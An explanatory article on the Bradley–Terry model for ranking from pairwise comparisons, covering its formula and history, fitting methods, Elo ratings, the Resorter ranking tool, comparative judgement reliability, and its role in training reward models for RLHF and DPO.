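# The Bradley–Terry model: ranking from noisy pairwise judgments

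## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn wins and losses into scores?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that ranks items from pairwise comparisons. Its input is a list of results in which one item beat another, such as a chess player winning a game, a taster preferring one recipe, or a reader picking one chatbot's answer over another's. The model uses these results to calculate a score for every item. The scores determine the ranking and can also be used to forecast the result for any pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. Chess federations rate players with a closely related model, AI developers train reward models with Bradley–Terry, and programs such as Resorter use it to rank one person's list of books or films.

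Counting wins would be enough if every item met every other equally often, but this rarely happens in real data. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and a list of just 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, more than most people will judge. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, analysed a study in which people looked at two photographed faces and said which person was older. The 9,097 photographs make about 41 million possible pairs, and the judges saw at most 247,531 of them, or 0.6 percent. Their answers were also noisy, since judges disagree and weaker items sometimes win. An item that has met only weak opponents can have a misleadingly high win rate, so a ranking method has to account for both who played whom and luck.

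### The formula

The model gives each item i a positive number p_i, its strength, and sets the chance of a win by each side's share of the total:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. An item of strength 30 beats one of strength 10 equally often, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two strengths.

It is often handier to work with logarithms. Write s_i = ln p_i and call this the item's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p_i then gives

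P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every score changes no difference and therefore no probability, so the data can't determine where zero lies, and a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to another score. Analysts set the zero point by convention. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so an item's strength equals its odds of beating an average item.

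### The product rule

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under the model, the odds of i beating j are p_i / p_j, so the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C and should win about 86 percent of the time. This product rule lets the model estimate the odds for pairs that have never met.

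Conversely, the product rule implies the Bradley–Terry model. The statistician I. J. Good derived the model this way in *On the Marking of Chess-Players* (1955), a note prompted by a British grading system under which players always benefited from playing someone rated more than 500 points higher. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) retrace his argument with some calculus in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, but there is a shorter version. Let r be any reference item, and let s_i be the logarithm of the odds of i over r. By the product rule, the odds of i over j are the odds of i over r times the odds of r over j. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the log-odds of r over j are −s_j. So the log-odds of i over j are s_i − s_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

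Jech argued in 1983 that the rule leads to the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues think "seems a little bold". The rule is an assumption about the world, and some preferences violate it, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Where the model came from

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, described the model as "discovered and rediscovered by various authors". In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published a related model for measuring things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. Ernst Zermelo, better known for set theory, then wrote down the Bradley–Terry formula in a paper on chess tournaments, which some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay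 mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952. Bradley had come to the subject through taste tests, and an example in their paper concerns roast pork. Lester Ford arrived at it again in 1957, apparently unaware of Zermelo's work or of Bradley and Terry's. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a version for choices among any number of options, in which an option's chance of selection is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, so some authors call it "Bradley–Terry–Luce".

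Thurstone's version assumes a different kind of noise. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Each look at an item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, the fluctuations follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the item with the higher impression at that moment wins. In the simplest case, all items fluctuate equally. The win probability then depends on the difference between the two typical values, as in Bradley–Terry, but it follows the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

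The choice between the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's hardly matters in practice. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry gives A a 90.0 percent chance of beating C, and Thurstone's model gives 91.1 percent. The predictions differ noticeably only for lopsided pairs. If both win rates are 90 percent instead, the models give A a 98.8 and 99.5 percent chance against C, so Bradley–Terry predicts about twice as many upsets. Bradley cites a 1958 comparison on typewriter carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models usually do. Bradley preferred the logistic form because it had more extensions.

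### Fitting the scores

So far the strengths have been given. Usually they are the unknowns, and the standard way to find them is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed results are most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the logarithm of that probability is

log L = Σ w_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j)

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. Now raise s_i a little. Each win over j pushes log L up at a rate of 1 − σ(s_i − s_j), the chance that i would have lost. Each loss to j pulls it down at a rate of σ(s_i − s_j), the chance that i would have won. Adding these up over all of i's games gives a slope of

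(actual wins of i) − (expected wins of i)

where the expected wins are the model's win probabilities summed over the games that i played. At the maximum every slope is zero. The fitted scores are therefore the ones that give each item exactly as many expected wins as it really had.

For example, four teams in a small league play 22 games, but A never plays C and B never plays D.

| Team | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Beat D | Wins / games | Strength | Score |
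|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | no games | 1 | 3 / 10 | 0.640 | −0.45 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | no games | 8 / 13 | 1.043 | 0.04 |
| C | no games | 3 | – | 1 | 4 / 12 | 0.660 | −0.42 |
| D | 4 | no games | 3 | – | 7 / 9 | 2.270 | 0.82 |

Team A's fitted chance of beating B is 0.640 / (0.640 + 1.043), or 38 percent, which gives 1.90 expected wins over five games. Its chance of beating D is 22 percent, which gives another 1.10 expected wins over five games. The total is 3.00, which matches the three games A won. Expected and actual wins match in the other rows too.

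Team D gets the highest score by a wide margin, even though B has the most wins. D won seven of its nine games, while B won eight of thirteen against the same opponents. D beat A four games to one and C three to one, while B beat A three to two and C five to three. The product rule gives two rough estimates of D's odds of beating B: 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 through A and 3 × 3/5 = 1.80 through C. The fitted scores put the odds between these, at 2.270 / 1.043 = 2.18. D therefore has an estimated 68.5 percent chance of beating B, although the two teams never played each other.

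The slope for each item includes its total wins and its schedule, but not which opponents it beat. Suppose A had beaten B once more, B had beaten C once more, C had beaten D once more and D had beaten A once more, with the number of games in each pairing unchanged. Every team would keep its win total, so every fitted strength would stay the same, even though C and D would now have two wins each against the other. The fitted model's expected win totals always match the actual ones, but its predictions for individual pairs may not match the results and have to be checked separately.

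Bradley compares the model's predictions with the results of a taste test, which had 372 judgments on four versions of one product and never compared two of the versions with each other. The model predicts that version 1 would beat version 2 in about 24 of 140 comparisons, and it actually won 28. The predictions for the other pairs are closer to the results. Overall, the discrepancies are about as large as chance alone would produce.

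### Finding the maximum

No formula gives the strengths directly, so a computer starts from a guess and improves it. Zermelo's method comes from rearranging the balance of expected and actual wins. With n_ij for the number of games between i and j, it replaces each strength by

new p_i = (total wins of i) / Σ_j [ n_ij / (p_i + p_j) ]

and repeats until nothing moves. For team A, with every strength starting at 1, the first step gives 3 / (5/2 + 5/2) = 0.6. The method always reaches the maximum if there is one, but it can be slow. Newman published a faster alternative in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, grouping the same terms differently:

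new p_i = Σ_j [ w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j) ] / Σ_j [ w_ji / (p_i + p_j) ]

Each win in the numerator is now weighted by the chance that i would have lost, so beating a strong opponent counts for more. For team A, the first step gives 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43. After one pass through the four teams and rescaling, the strengths are 0.516, 1.413, 0.672 and 2.041. They settle at the values in the table after about a dozen passes.

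On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's method needed 12 iterations on average, while Zermelo's needed about 1,270. The gains were smaller on real data, with 22 iterations against 911 for the photographs and 15 against 49 for a season of American football. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that this speed depends on updating the strengths one after another, using the newest values at each step. A program that updates them all at once may never converge.

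Sometimes no set of finite scores makes the results most probable. If D had won all nine of its games, raising D's score would always make the results more probable, so the score would grow without limit. Ford's 1957 paper gives the exact condition for finite scores, which is that however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. The four teams meet this condition because A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. Two leagues that never play each other don't meet it, and neither does any data set with an unbeaten or winless item. Newman had to drop three of 66 wild vervet monkeys from a study of dominance for this reason.

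Dropping items leaves the ranking incomplete, so the usual remedy is a mild prior assumption that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Newman describes one that amounts to giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. An item with five wins and no losses against average opposition then has a record of six wins and one loss. Its strength is 6 instead of infinity, and its chance of beating an average item is 86 percent.

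The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. The simplest fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which leaves all the equations above unchanged. Davidson proposed a more careful method in 1970, adding a number ν that controls how common ties are. Two equally strong items then tie with probability ν / (1 + ν), and ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

### Elo ratings: the same model, one game at a time

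Refitting everything after each game was out of the question for a chess federation in the 1960s. Arpad Elo's rating system, which American chess adopted early in that decade and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s, needs only the two players' current ratings and the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry score multiplied by 400 / ln 10 (about 174), plus a constant. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, team D is 135 points above team B.

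The update rule is also Bradley–Terry in disguise. For a single game, the slope of log L with respect to the player's score is the result minus the expected result, exactly as in the fitting above but with one game in place of all of them. To climb towards the maximum, move the score a small step η in the direction of the slope:

new s_i = old s_i + η × (result − expected result)

and move the opponent's score by the same amount the other way. Multiplying through by 400 / ln 10 gives Elo's rule, with K = 400η / ln 10. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a platform for rating AI agents from head-to-head votes, sets out this derivation. Engineers know the procedure as stochastic gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Elo does not seem to have planned it that way. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that the original system used the normal curve,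 and that with the normal curve the same update is not a gradient step on Thurstone's model. It became one when the logistic curve took over.

When a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, the stronger player's expected result is 0.76. With K = 20, that player gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points for a win, and loses 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 for a loss or 5.2 for a draw. If the ratings are right and there are no draws, the player wins about 76 percent of the time, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. When the ratings are wrong, the average change moves them in the right direction.

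The shortcut's ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 and each beat the other once, again with K = 20, the first winner goes up to 1510, is then a slight favourite, and loses 10.6 points in the second game, finishing at 1499.4. The other finishes at 1500.6. A full refit would give them equal scores. The difference is tiny here, but it does not go away with more data, because with a fixed K the latest games always move the ratings by about as much as the earliest did. This sensitivity to recent games is partly useful for chess players, whose ability changes, but it only adds noise when ranking a fixed set of items.

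This is why leaderboards for AI systems tend to refit their scores. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, chose Bradley–Terry over Elo because it is more stable, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). *CoArena* uses both methods, updating a running rating after each vote but publishing ratings refitted to all the results. The K for the running rating shrinks from 48 for a new agent towards 12 for one with a long record, so an agent's rating adjusts quickly at first and changes less as results accumulate.

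A plain Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on five games or five hundred. Glicko, Mark Glickman's later extension of Elo, stores a margin of uncertainty with each rating. TrueSkill, a later system built to match players on Xbox Live, describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean and a spread, where the spread represents the uncertainty.

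## How can one person rank a long list with it?

People who rate films or books for years tend to end up with ratings crowded near the top of the scale. Gwern Branwen's *Resorting Media Ratings* reports that over half of the author's own anime ratings fell between 8 and 10, so the ten-point scale had in practice shrunk to "crap/good/great". A rating that takes ten values equally often carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information, while one that takes three values equally often carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, less than half as much.

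A person can spread the ratings out again by hand for 10 or 20 items, but Branwen had 408 anime and 2,059 books. Most people can say which of two books they prefer, even though nobody can say that a book belongs in 501st place out of 1,000. Branwen therefore wrote Resorter, a command-line program that prompts the user to compare pairs of items and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers.

### Sorting when the judge makes mistakes

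Ordinary sorting algorithms also work from pairwise comparisons. The good ones need about n log₂ n of them for n items, or 664 for a list of 100, because they skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. This is a weakness when the judge is a person, who can make mistakes. Suppose a judge compares films from two sorted lists of 1,000 films each, and prefers the worst film on the first list to the best film on the second. A sorting algorithm will then place every film on the first list above every film on the second. That one answer settles a million pairs, and if it was a mistake, no later step will correct it.

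The obvious repair is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. The number of repeats has to grow with log n to get the whole list right, which brings the total to the order of n (log n)². Feige and colleagues showed in 1994 that a cleverer method needs only the order of n log n. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, then found the exact cost for long lists when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p:

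[ 1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ] × n log₂ n

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, in bits. The first term roughly accounts for the comparisons needed to find the order, since specifying an order takes about n log₂ n bits and each answer gives I(p) bits. The second accounts for comparing neighbours in the list often enough that probably no pair is in the wrong order. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, the bracket comes to 2.28, so this judge needs a little over twice as many comparisons as a perfect one.

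The result assumes that asking again produces an independent answer. But a person who has just said which of two films they prefer will mostly remember that answer and repeat it, even if it was a mistake. Gu and Xu point out that if each pair can come up only once, no method can reliably recover the exact order. For error rates below 1 in 16, one method still very probably puts every item within some multiple of log n places of its true position, which is probably accurate enough for a list of films.

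### How Resorter works

Resorter reads a file of items, with old ratings if the user has them. It compares each item's rating with the next one's, counting a higher rating as a win and equal ratings as a tie, so a list of 100 items begins with 99 comparisons. Branwen calls this a hack. It is crude because a 10 followed by a 9 counts the same as a 10 followed by a 1, and because these comparisons keep their full weight to the end, even though the user wants to correct the old ratings.

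The program then fits the model, asks about one pair, adds the answer to the data and fits the model again. The user can pick either item, call a tie, skip the question or quit.

Resorter chooses pairs by standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain an estimated score is. Branwen found that always asking about the two most uncertain items kept repeating the same questions, so Resorter also makes some random picks. According to the page's prose, the program usually goes to the most uncertain item and occasionally picks at random, but in the code only every third question starts from the item with the largest standard error, and the others start from a random item. Either way, the opponent is one of the item's two neighbours in the current ranking, normally the one with the larger standard error.

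After the last question, Resorter fits the model again and divides the ranking into levels, by default five of equal size. Branwen would rather put most items into one large "meh" level and keep the top levels small, since people mainly use ratings to find the best things.

By default, the program asks n ln n + 1 questions, rounded to a whole number, which is 462 for 100 items. That is too few for a complete order. A hundred items have 100! possible orders, and log₂(100!) is about 525, so even a perfect judge with no prior ratings would have to answer at least 525 yes-or-no questions. Sorting the same items into five levels of 20 takes only about 220 bits of information, which a judge who errs 10 percent of the time could supply in a little over 410 answers if every question were ideal. The default is therefore reasonable for sorting into levels, but the order within a level is unreliable.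 For Branwen's 408 anime, the default is 2,454 questions, though the program's help text suggests that a number proportional to n is enough for a list that already has ratings.

### A sample session

*Resorting Media Ratings* includes a session with 23 anime that had old ratings of 10, 9, 7 or 6. After three answers, the scores fall into three blocks. The two items rated 6 are at −20.6, the six rated 7 are at 0, and the fifteen rated 9 or 10 are between 19 and 23. A gap of 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to 1 that the higher-scored item wins a comparison. Outside the middle block, every standard error is about 18,026.

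This happened because the data fail Ford's condition for finite scores. No item rated 7 had yet beaten or tied one rated 9 or 10, and no item rated 6 had beaten or tied one rated 7. The gaps between the blocks could therefore grow without limit, and the software stopped once the improvement in fit became too small to register. The 9s and 10s form a single block because the user had called *RahXephon* (a 9) and *Perfect Blue* (a 10) a tie.

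A less obvious problem is that a large standard error in the middle block may only mean that an item is many comparisons away from an arbitrary reference point. The software fixes one item's score at zero, here *Chobits*, and measures all the others from it. *Chobits* therefore has a standard error of 0, the items next to it in the file have 2.00, the next ones out 2.83, and the one after that 3.46. The nonzero values are 2 times the square root of the number of comparisons (1, 2 or 3) between the item and *Chobits*. Measuring from a reference item may partly explain why the greedy rule kept returning to the same items.

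The session probably comes from an older version, since its questions are worded differently from those in the current code. During the questioning, the current code turns on an option called bias reduction, a method David Firth published in 1993. According to *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software Resorter uses, this always keeps scores and standard errors finite. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that the method amounts to adding a fraction of an imaginary win to both items in each pair, with larger fractions for the pairs that most influence the fit. Resorter's final fit leaves the option off, so its raw scores can still grow without limit. This matters less for the levels, which depend only on the order.

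### Knowing when to stop

Branwen objects that Resorter gives no principled measure of how uncertain the ranking is, so the user can't tell when to stop, and its questions may be poorly chosen. The average standard error is little help. In the sample session it falls from 70,182 to 13,106 after two answers, later climbs to 16,653, and is 12,644 before the last question. Branwen wanted a statement such as "90% probability that all media are at least in their correct bucket".

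A Bayesian version could provide one. It would start from a prior distribution over the scores and update it with each answer to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each set of scores is. The program could draw 100 sets of scores from the posterior, cut each into levels and count how often an item changes level. Branwen decided against this because a fit took about a second, and the next question should appear within a tenth of a second. Finding the most informative question in a list of 20 items would mean trying all 190 pairs with about ten fits each, or half an hour of computing per question. Answering five extra questions takes the user only a few seconds.

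Max Niederman's *Fullrank* (2025) is a faster Bayesian alternative. It replaces Bradley–Terry with Thurstone's model, in which the noise is normally distributed, and gives the scores a normal prior. The scores and noise together then follow one large normal distribution, and the answer "A beats B" rules out the part in which B came out ahead. This leaves the scores with a known distribution, the unified skew-normal, which Fullrank samples in two steps. It first draws noisy score differences that agree with every answer so far, then draws scores given those differences. The prior keeps all the scores finite, and the user can estimate probabilities by counting draws, such as the share in which a given item is the best.

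Only the first step is slow. On Niederman's laptop, a draw takes a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and 50 milliseconds with up to about 200, Resorter's default number for a list of 50. Niederman doubts that the program would be useful for many hundreds of items. Choosing the next pair needs no draws, but it relies on a shortcut that seems to work well and that Niederman has not been able to prove. Deciding when to stop is also only partly solved. The natural measure of remaining uncertainty, the entropy of the whole posterior, is the one quantity that Niederman found prohibitively slow to compute.

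### Why close pairs make a ranking look too good

Resorter always pairs neighbours because lopsided comparisons give little information. If one item has probability p of winning, the information in the comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest for an even match. Schools research has used the same idea, called adaptive comparative judgement. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a British project in which 28 judges compared 357 pupils' design portfolios. The software was designed to choose pairs with odds of 2 to 1, which give about 90 percent as much information as an even match and are easier to judge.

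Adaptive pairing has a side effect on the statistic that exam researchers use to decide whether a ranking is reliable:

reliability = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The result is meant to be the share of the variation that reflects real differences between items, so it should be near zero when the answers are random. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report simulations in which random answers produced values above 0.8 when the pairs were chosen adaptively.

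For example, if a judge compares 100 equally good essays by tossing a coin, about six will win all of their first four rounds. With random pairing, these six would then mostly meet essays with lower scores and lose about half the time, so their scores would fall. Adaptive pairing instead matches them with each other. The winners' scores rise further because they beat high-scoring essays, while the losers' scores drop only a little because they lost to high-scoring essays. The top of the list hardly ever meets the bottom, so there are few direct comparisons to correct the large gap that the model gets by adding up many small ones. The variance of the scores grows, and the reliability rises with it.

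Critics objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so Vitello and Bramley (2017) tested adaptive pairing on real school essays in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. One group of examiners judged 150 essays with adaptive pairing, and a second group judged the same essays with random pairing. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing to check the scale. In the final figures, published in 2018, the adaptive ranking had an apparent reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction for the stretched scale. Random pairing gave 0.72. But the scores from random pairing agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so the higher reliability did not mean a better ranking.

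Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these essays and measured the stretching. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.60 with adaptive pairing, against 1.52 when they combined all the data. The bias reduction that Resorter uses lowered it only to 4.02. They got a better result by giving every pair of essays, including pairs that were never compared, a tiny fraction of an imaginary win each way. This lowered the standard deviation to 1.91, or to 1.43 with a stronger setting, although the stronger setting seemed to squeeze the scores too much when the pairing was random.

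Luck and the choice of opponents stretch the gaps between scores with or without a panel of judges, so one person's Resorter scores should be stretched too. Cutting the ranking into levels discards these gaps, so the levels are a safer output than the scores.

### How many comparisons are enough?

In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected data from 101 judging sessions and recommended making ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20. For a list of 100, that is 1,000 comparisons, over twice Resorter's default of 462.

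The recommendation is based on the 64 sessions that were definitely not adaptive, where 20 appearances per item tended to give a reliability of at least 0.8. The recommended number of comparisons grows in proportion to n, rather than the n log n that sorting theory requires for an exact order, because a ranking can reach a reliability of 0.8 with many neighbouring items swapped.

How far this applies to one person depends on where the noise comes from. In a panel, some of it comes from disagreement between judges. Three sessions in which members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 appearances per item, and Kinnear and colleagues suggest this is because people's tastes differ. One person has only their own inconsistency to average out, so they may need fewer comparisons. With a panel, though, researchers can check the ranking by splitting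 the judges into two random groups, fitting a ranking to each and seeing whether the two agree. The closest check for one person is to rank the list again some weeks later, when the first answers have faded from memory.

A panel also pools its members' knowledge, and Kinnear and colleagues cite advice to use at least ten judges for this reason. Someone ranking their favourite films hardly needs this, because they are the only authority on their own taste. Pooling matters a good deal more when ranking job applicants, because making more comparisons won't correct one person's blind spots.

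### What a score gap means

A gap between two scores measures how consistently the judge prefers one item to the other, not how much better that item is. Someone offered either £10 or £11 will take the £11 every time, so the score gap is unlimited even though the amounts differ by only £1. The same person might choose the opera over a football match on six evenings out of ten, which gives a gap of only 0.4, and still care a great deal each evening about which one they get.

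A judge who wants to know how much better one item is than another has to estimate the ratio directly. In 2022 Nuño Sempere had six researchers from the effective altruism movement do this for 15 pieces of research. An app showed them two at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. The six put the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about the ratios. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude from the least to the most valuable work, another's spanned 12.6, and the average was 7.6.

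The participants also contradicted themselves. One researcher judged work M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. This implies that M is worth 400 times as much as J, but when comparing the two directly, the researcher answered 33 times. In another case the two figures were 10 and 50,000. The participants had spent only an hour or two each, and Sempere thought more time would have improved their answers. The app could not have caught anyone contradicting their own order, because it chose its questions using merge sort, a sorting algorithm, so that no cycle could arise.

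Ratio answers can still go into a model much like Bradley–Terry, which treats the logarithm of each answer as a noisy measurement of s_i − s_j and fits the scores by least squares. If all four answers about J, K, L and M are equally noisy, the direct comparison of J and M gets three times the weight of the chain, because the chain accumulates the errors of three judgments. The best estimate is then that M is worth about 62 times as much as J.

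## How does it turn human preferences into a training signal for AI?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. The most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer, so developers train the model further, which requires a measure of how good an answer is. Nobody can write down a formula for this, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons. Judges pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to their choices, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

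The reward r(x, y) is the Bradley–Terry score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to video games and simulated robots, and likened the rewards to Elo ratings. Judges compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Judges preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

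### The loss

A network learns by reducing a number called the loss. For a reward model, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_win) − r(x, y_lose))

Summing this loss over all comparisons gives −log L, so minimizing the total loss maximizes the likelihood L. If the winning answer's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, the model's probability for the judge's choice is 73 percent and the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. If the rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69.

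As with Elo ratings, a more surprising result gives the gap a stronger push, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. But an Elo update changes only two ratings, while a training step changes parameters that the network uses to score every answer, so one comparison also shifts the rewards of other answers.

If a judge clicks the wrong button when one option is clearly better, the loss can be very large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the predicted probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, so the loss on any one comparison never exceeds 3.0.

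### One comparison per answer

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the data used to train reward models with the data behind the chatbot leaderboard Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard had 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots. Each vote compares two chatbots, so each chatbot averaged over 26,000 comparisons. In a typical data set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons.

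Fitting a separate score for each answer would not work, because every winner is unbeaten and its score would grow without limit. Even perfect scores for these answers would be of little use, since the language model will write new answers during training.

The network avoids both problems by calculating the score from the text. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Because the same parameters score every answer, the network can learn from thousands of unrelated comparisons, for example, that judges dislike answers that ignore part of the question. Springall had already written Bradley–Terry scores as a weighted sum of an item's features in 1973, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models as a nonlinear version of the same approach.

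Sun and colleagues proved that a suitable network recovers the differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward varies smoothly with the numerical representation of the text. The estimates are worst for pairs with very unequal rewards, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 100 percent produces a large error in the estimated reward difference.

Ouyang and colleagues had judges rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Shuffling all the comparisons into one data set made the network overfit after a single pass, so they processed each prompt's comparisons together. The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by judges whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of choices by other judges.

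### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also list the formula's assumptions about judges. Every answer has one true value. Each judge adds a personal bias to each answer's value and always picks the answer with the higher total. Across judges, the difference between the biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. The randomness therefore comes from which judge sees the pair. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead. The equal spread is hard to believe, since judges probably disagree more about two poems than about two solutions to an equation.

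For some purposes, a reward model may not need accurate probabilities. One common use is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Any reward function that puts the answers in the right order will pick the same one. Sun and colleagues therefore propose using a plain classifier. They discard the pairing, label each answer "won" or "lost", train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and answer, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

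"Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in over 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two data sets, and varying amounts and quality of data. In each run, the reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and a separate "golden" reward model measured the improvement. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy. But Bradley–Terry did better when under 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

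Human labels are probably noisier than that. Ouyang and colleagues' judges agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16 percent if every pair has a right answer and judges err independently at the same rate. But the labels in the experiment came from the golden reward model with added noise, so there was always one true ranking. The noise also followed the logistic curve, so Bradley–Terry did worse even though its assumption about noise held. The experiment tested only the selection of the best answer from a list, whereas the usual form of RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

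### Training the language model

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability before this stage of training. The usual RLHF objective is to make the average value of

r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

as high as possible. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates. The best possible solution has an exact form:

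π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training towards this solution multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20 and a gap of 1 by about 22,000. Stretching the rewards would therefore produce a different language model, even if their order stayed the same.

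Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The loss becomes

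−ln σ( β ln [ π(y_win | x) / π_ref(y_win | x) ] − β ln [ π(y_lose | x) / π_ref(y_lose | x) ] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on this loss. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one. The gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, which gives a 53 percent chance for the winner and a loss of 0.63. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on summaries and dialogue. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite later studies in which standard RLHF did better when the comparisons covered too narrow a range of answers. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while standard RLHF keeps generating new ones.

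Azar and colleagues raised another objection in 2023, which Sun and colleagues and Raheja and Pochhi both report. If judges always prefer one answer, the fitted gap between the two scores grows without limit, as it does for any unbeaten item. This happens often, because a pair judged only once always looks unanimous. In DPO, an infinite gap means the losing answer's probability falls to zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for drifting no longer limits how far the model moves.

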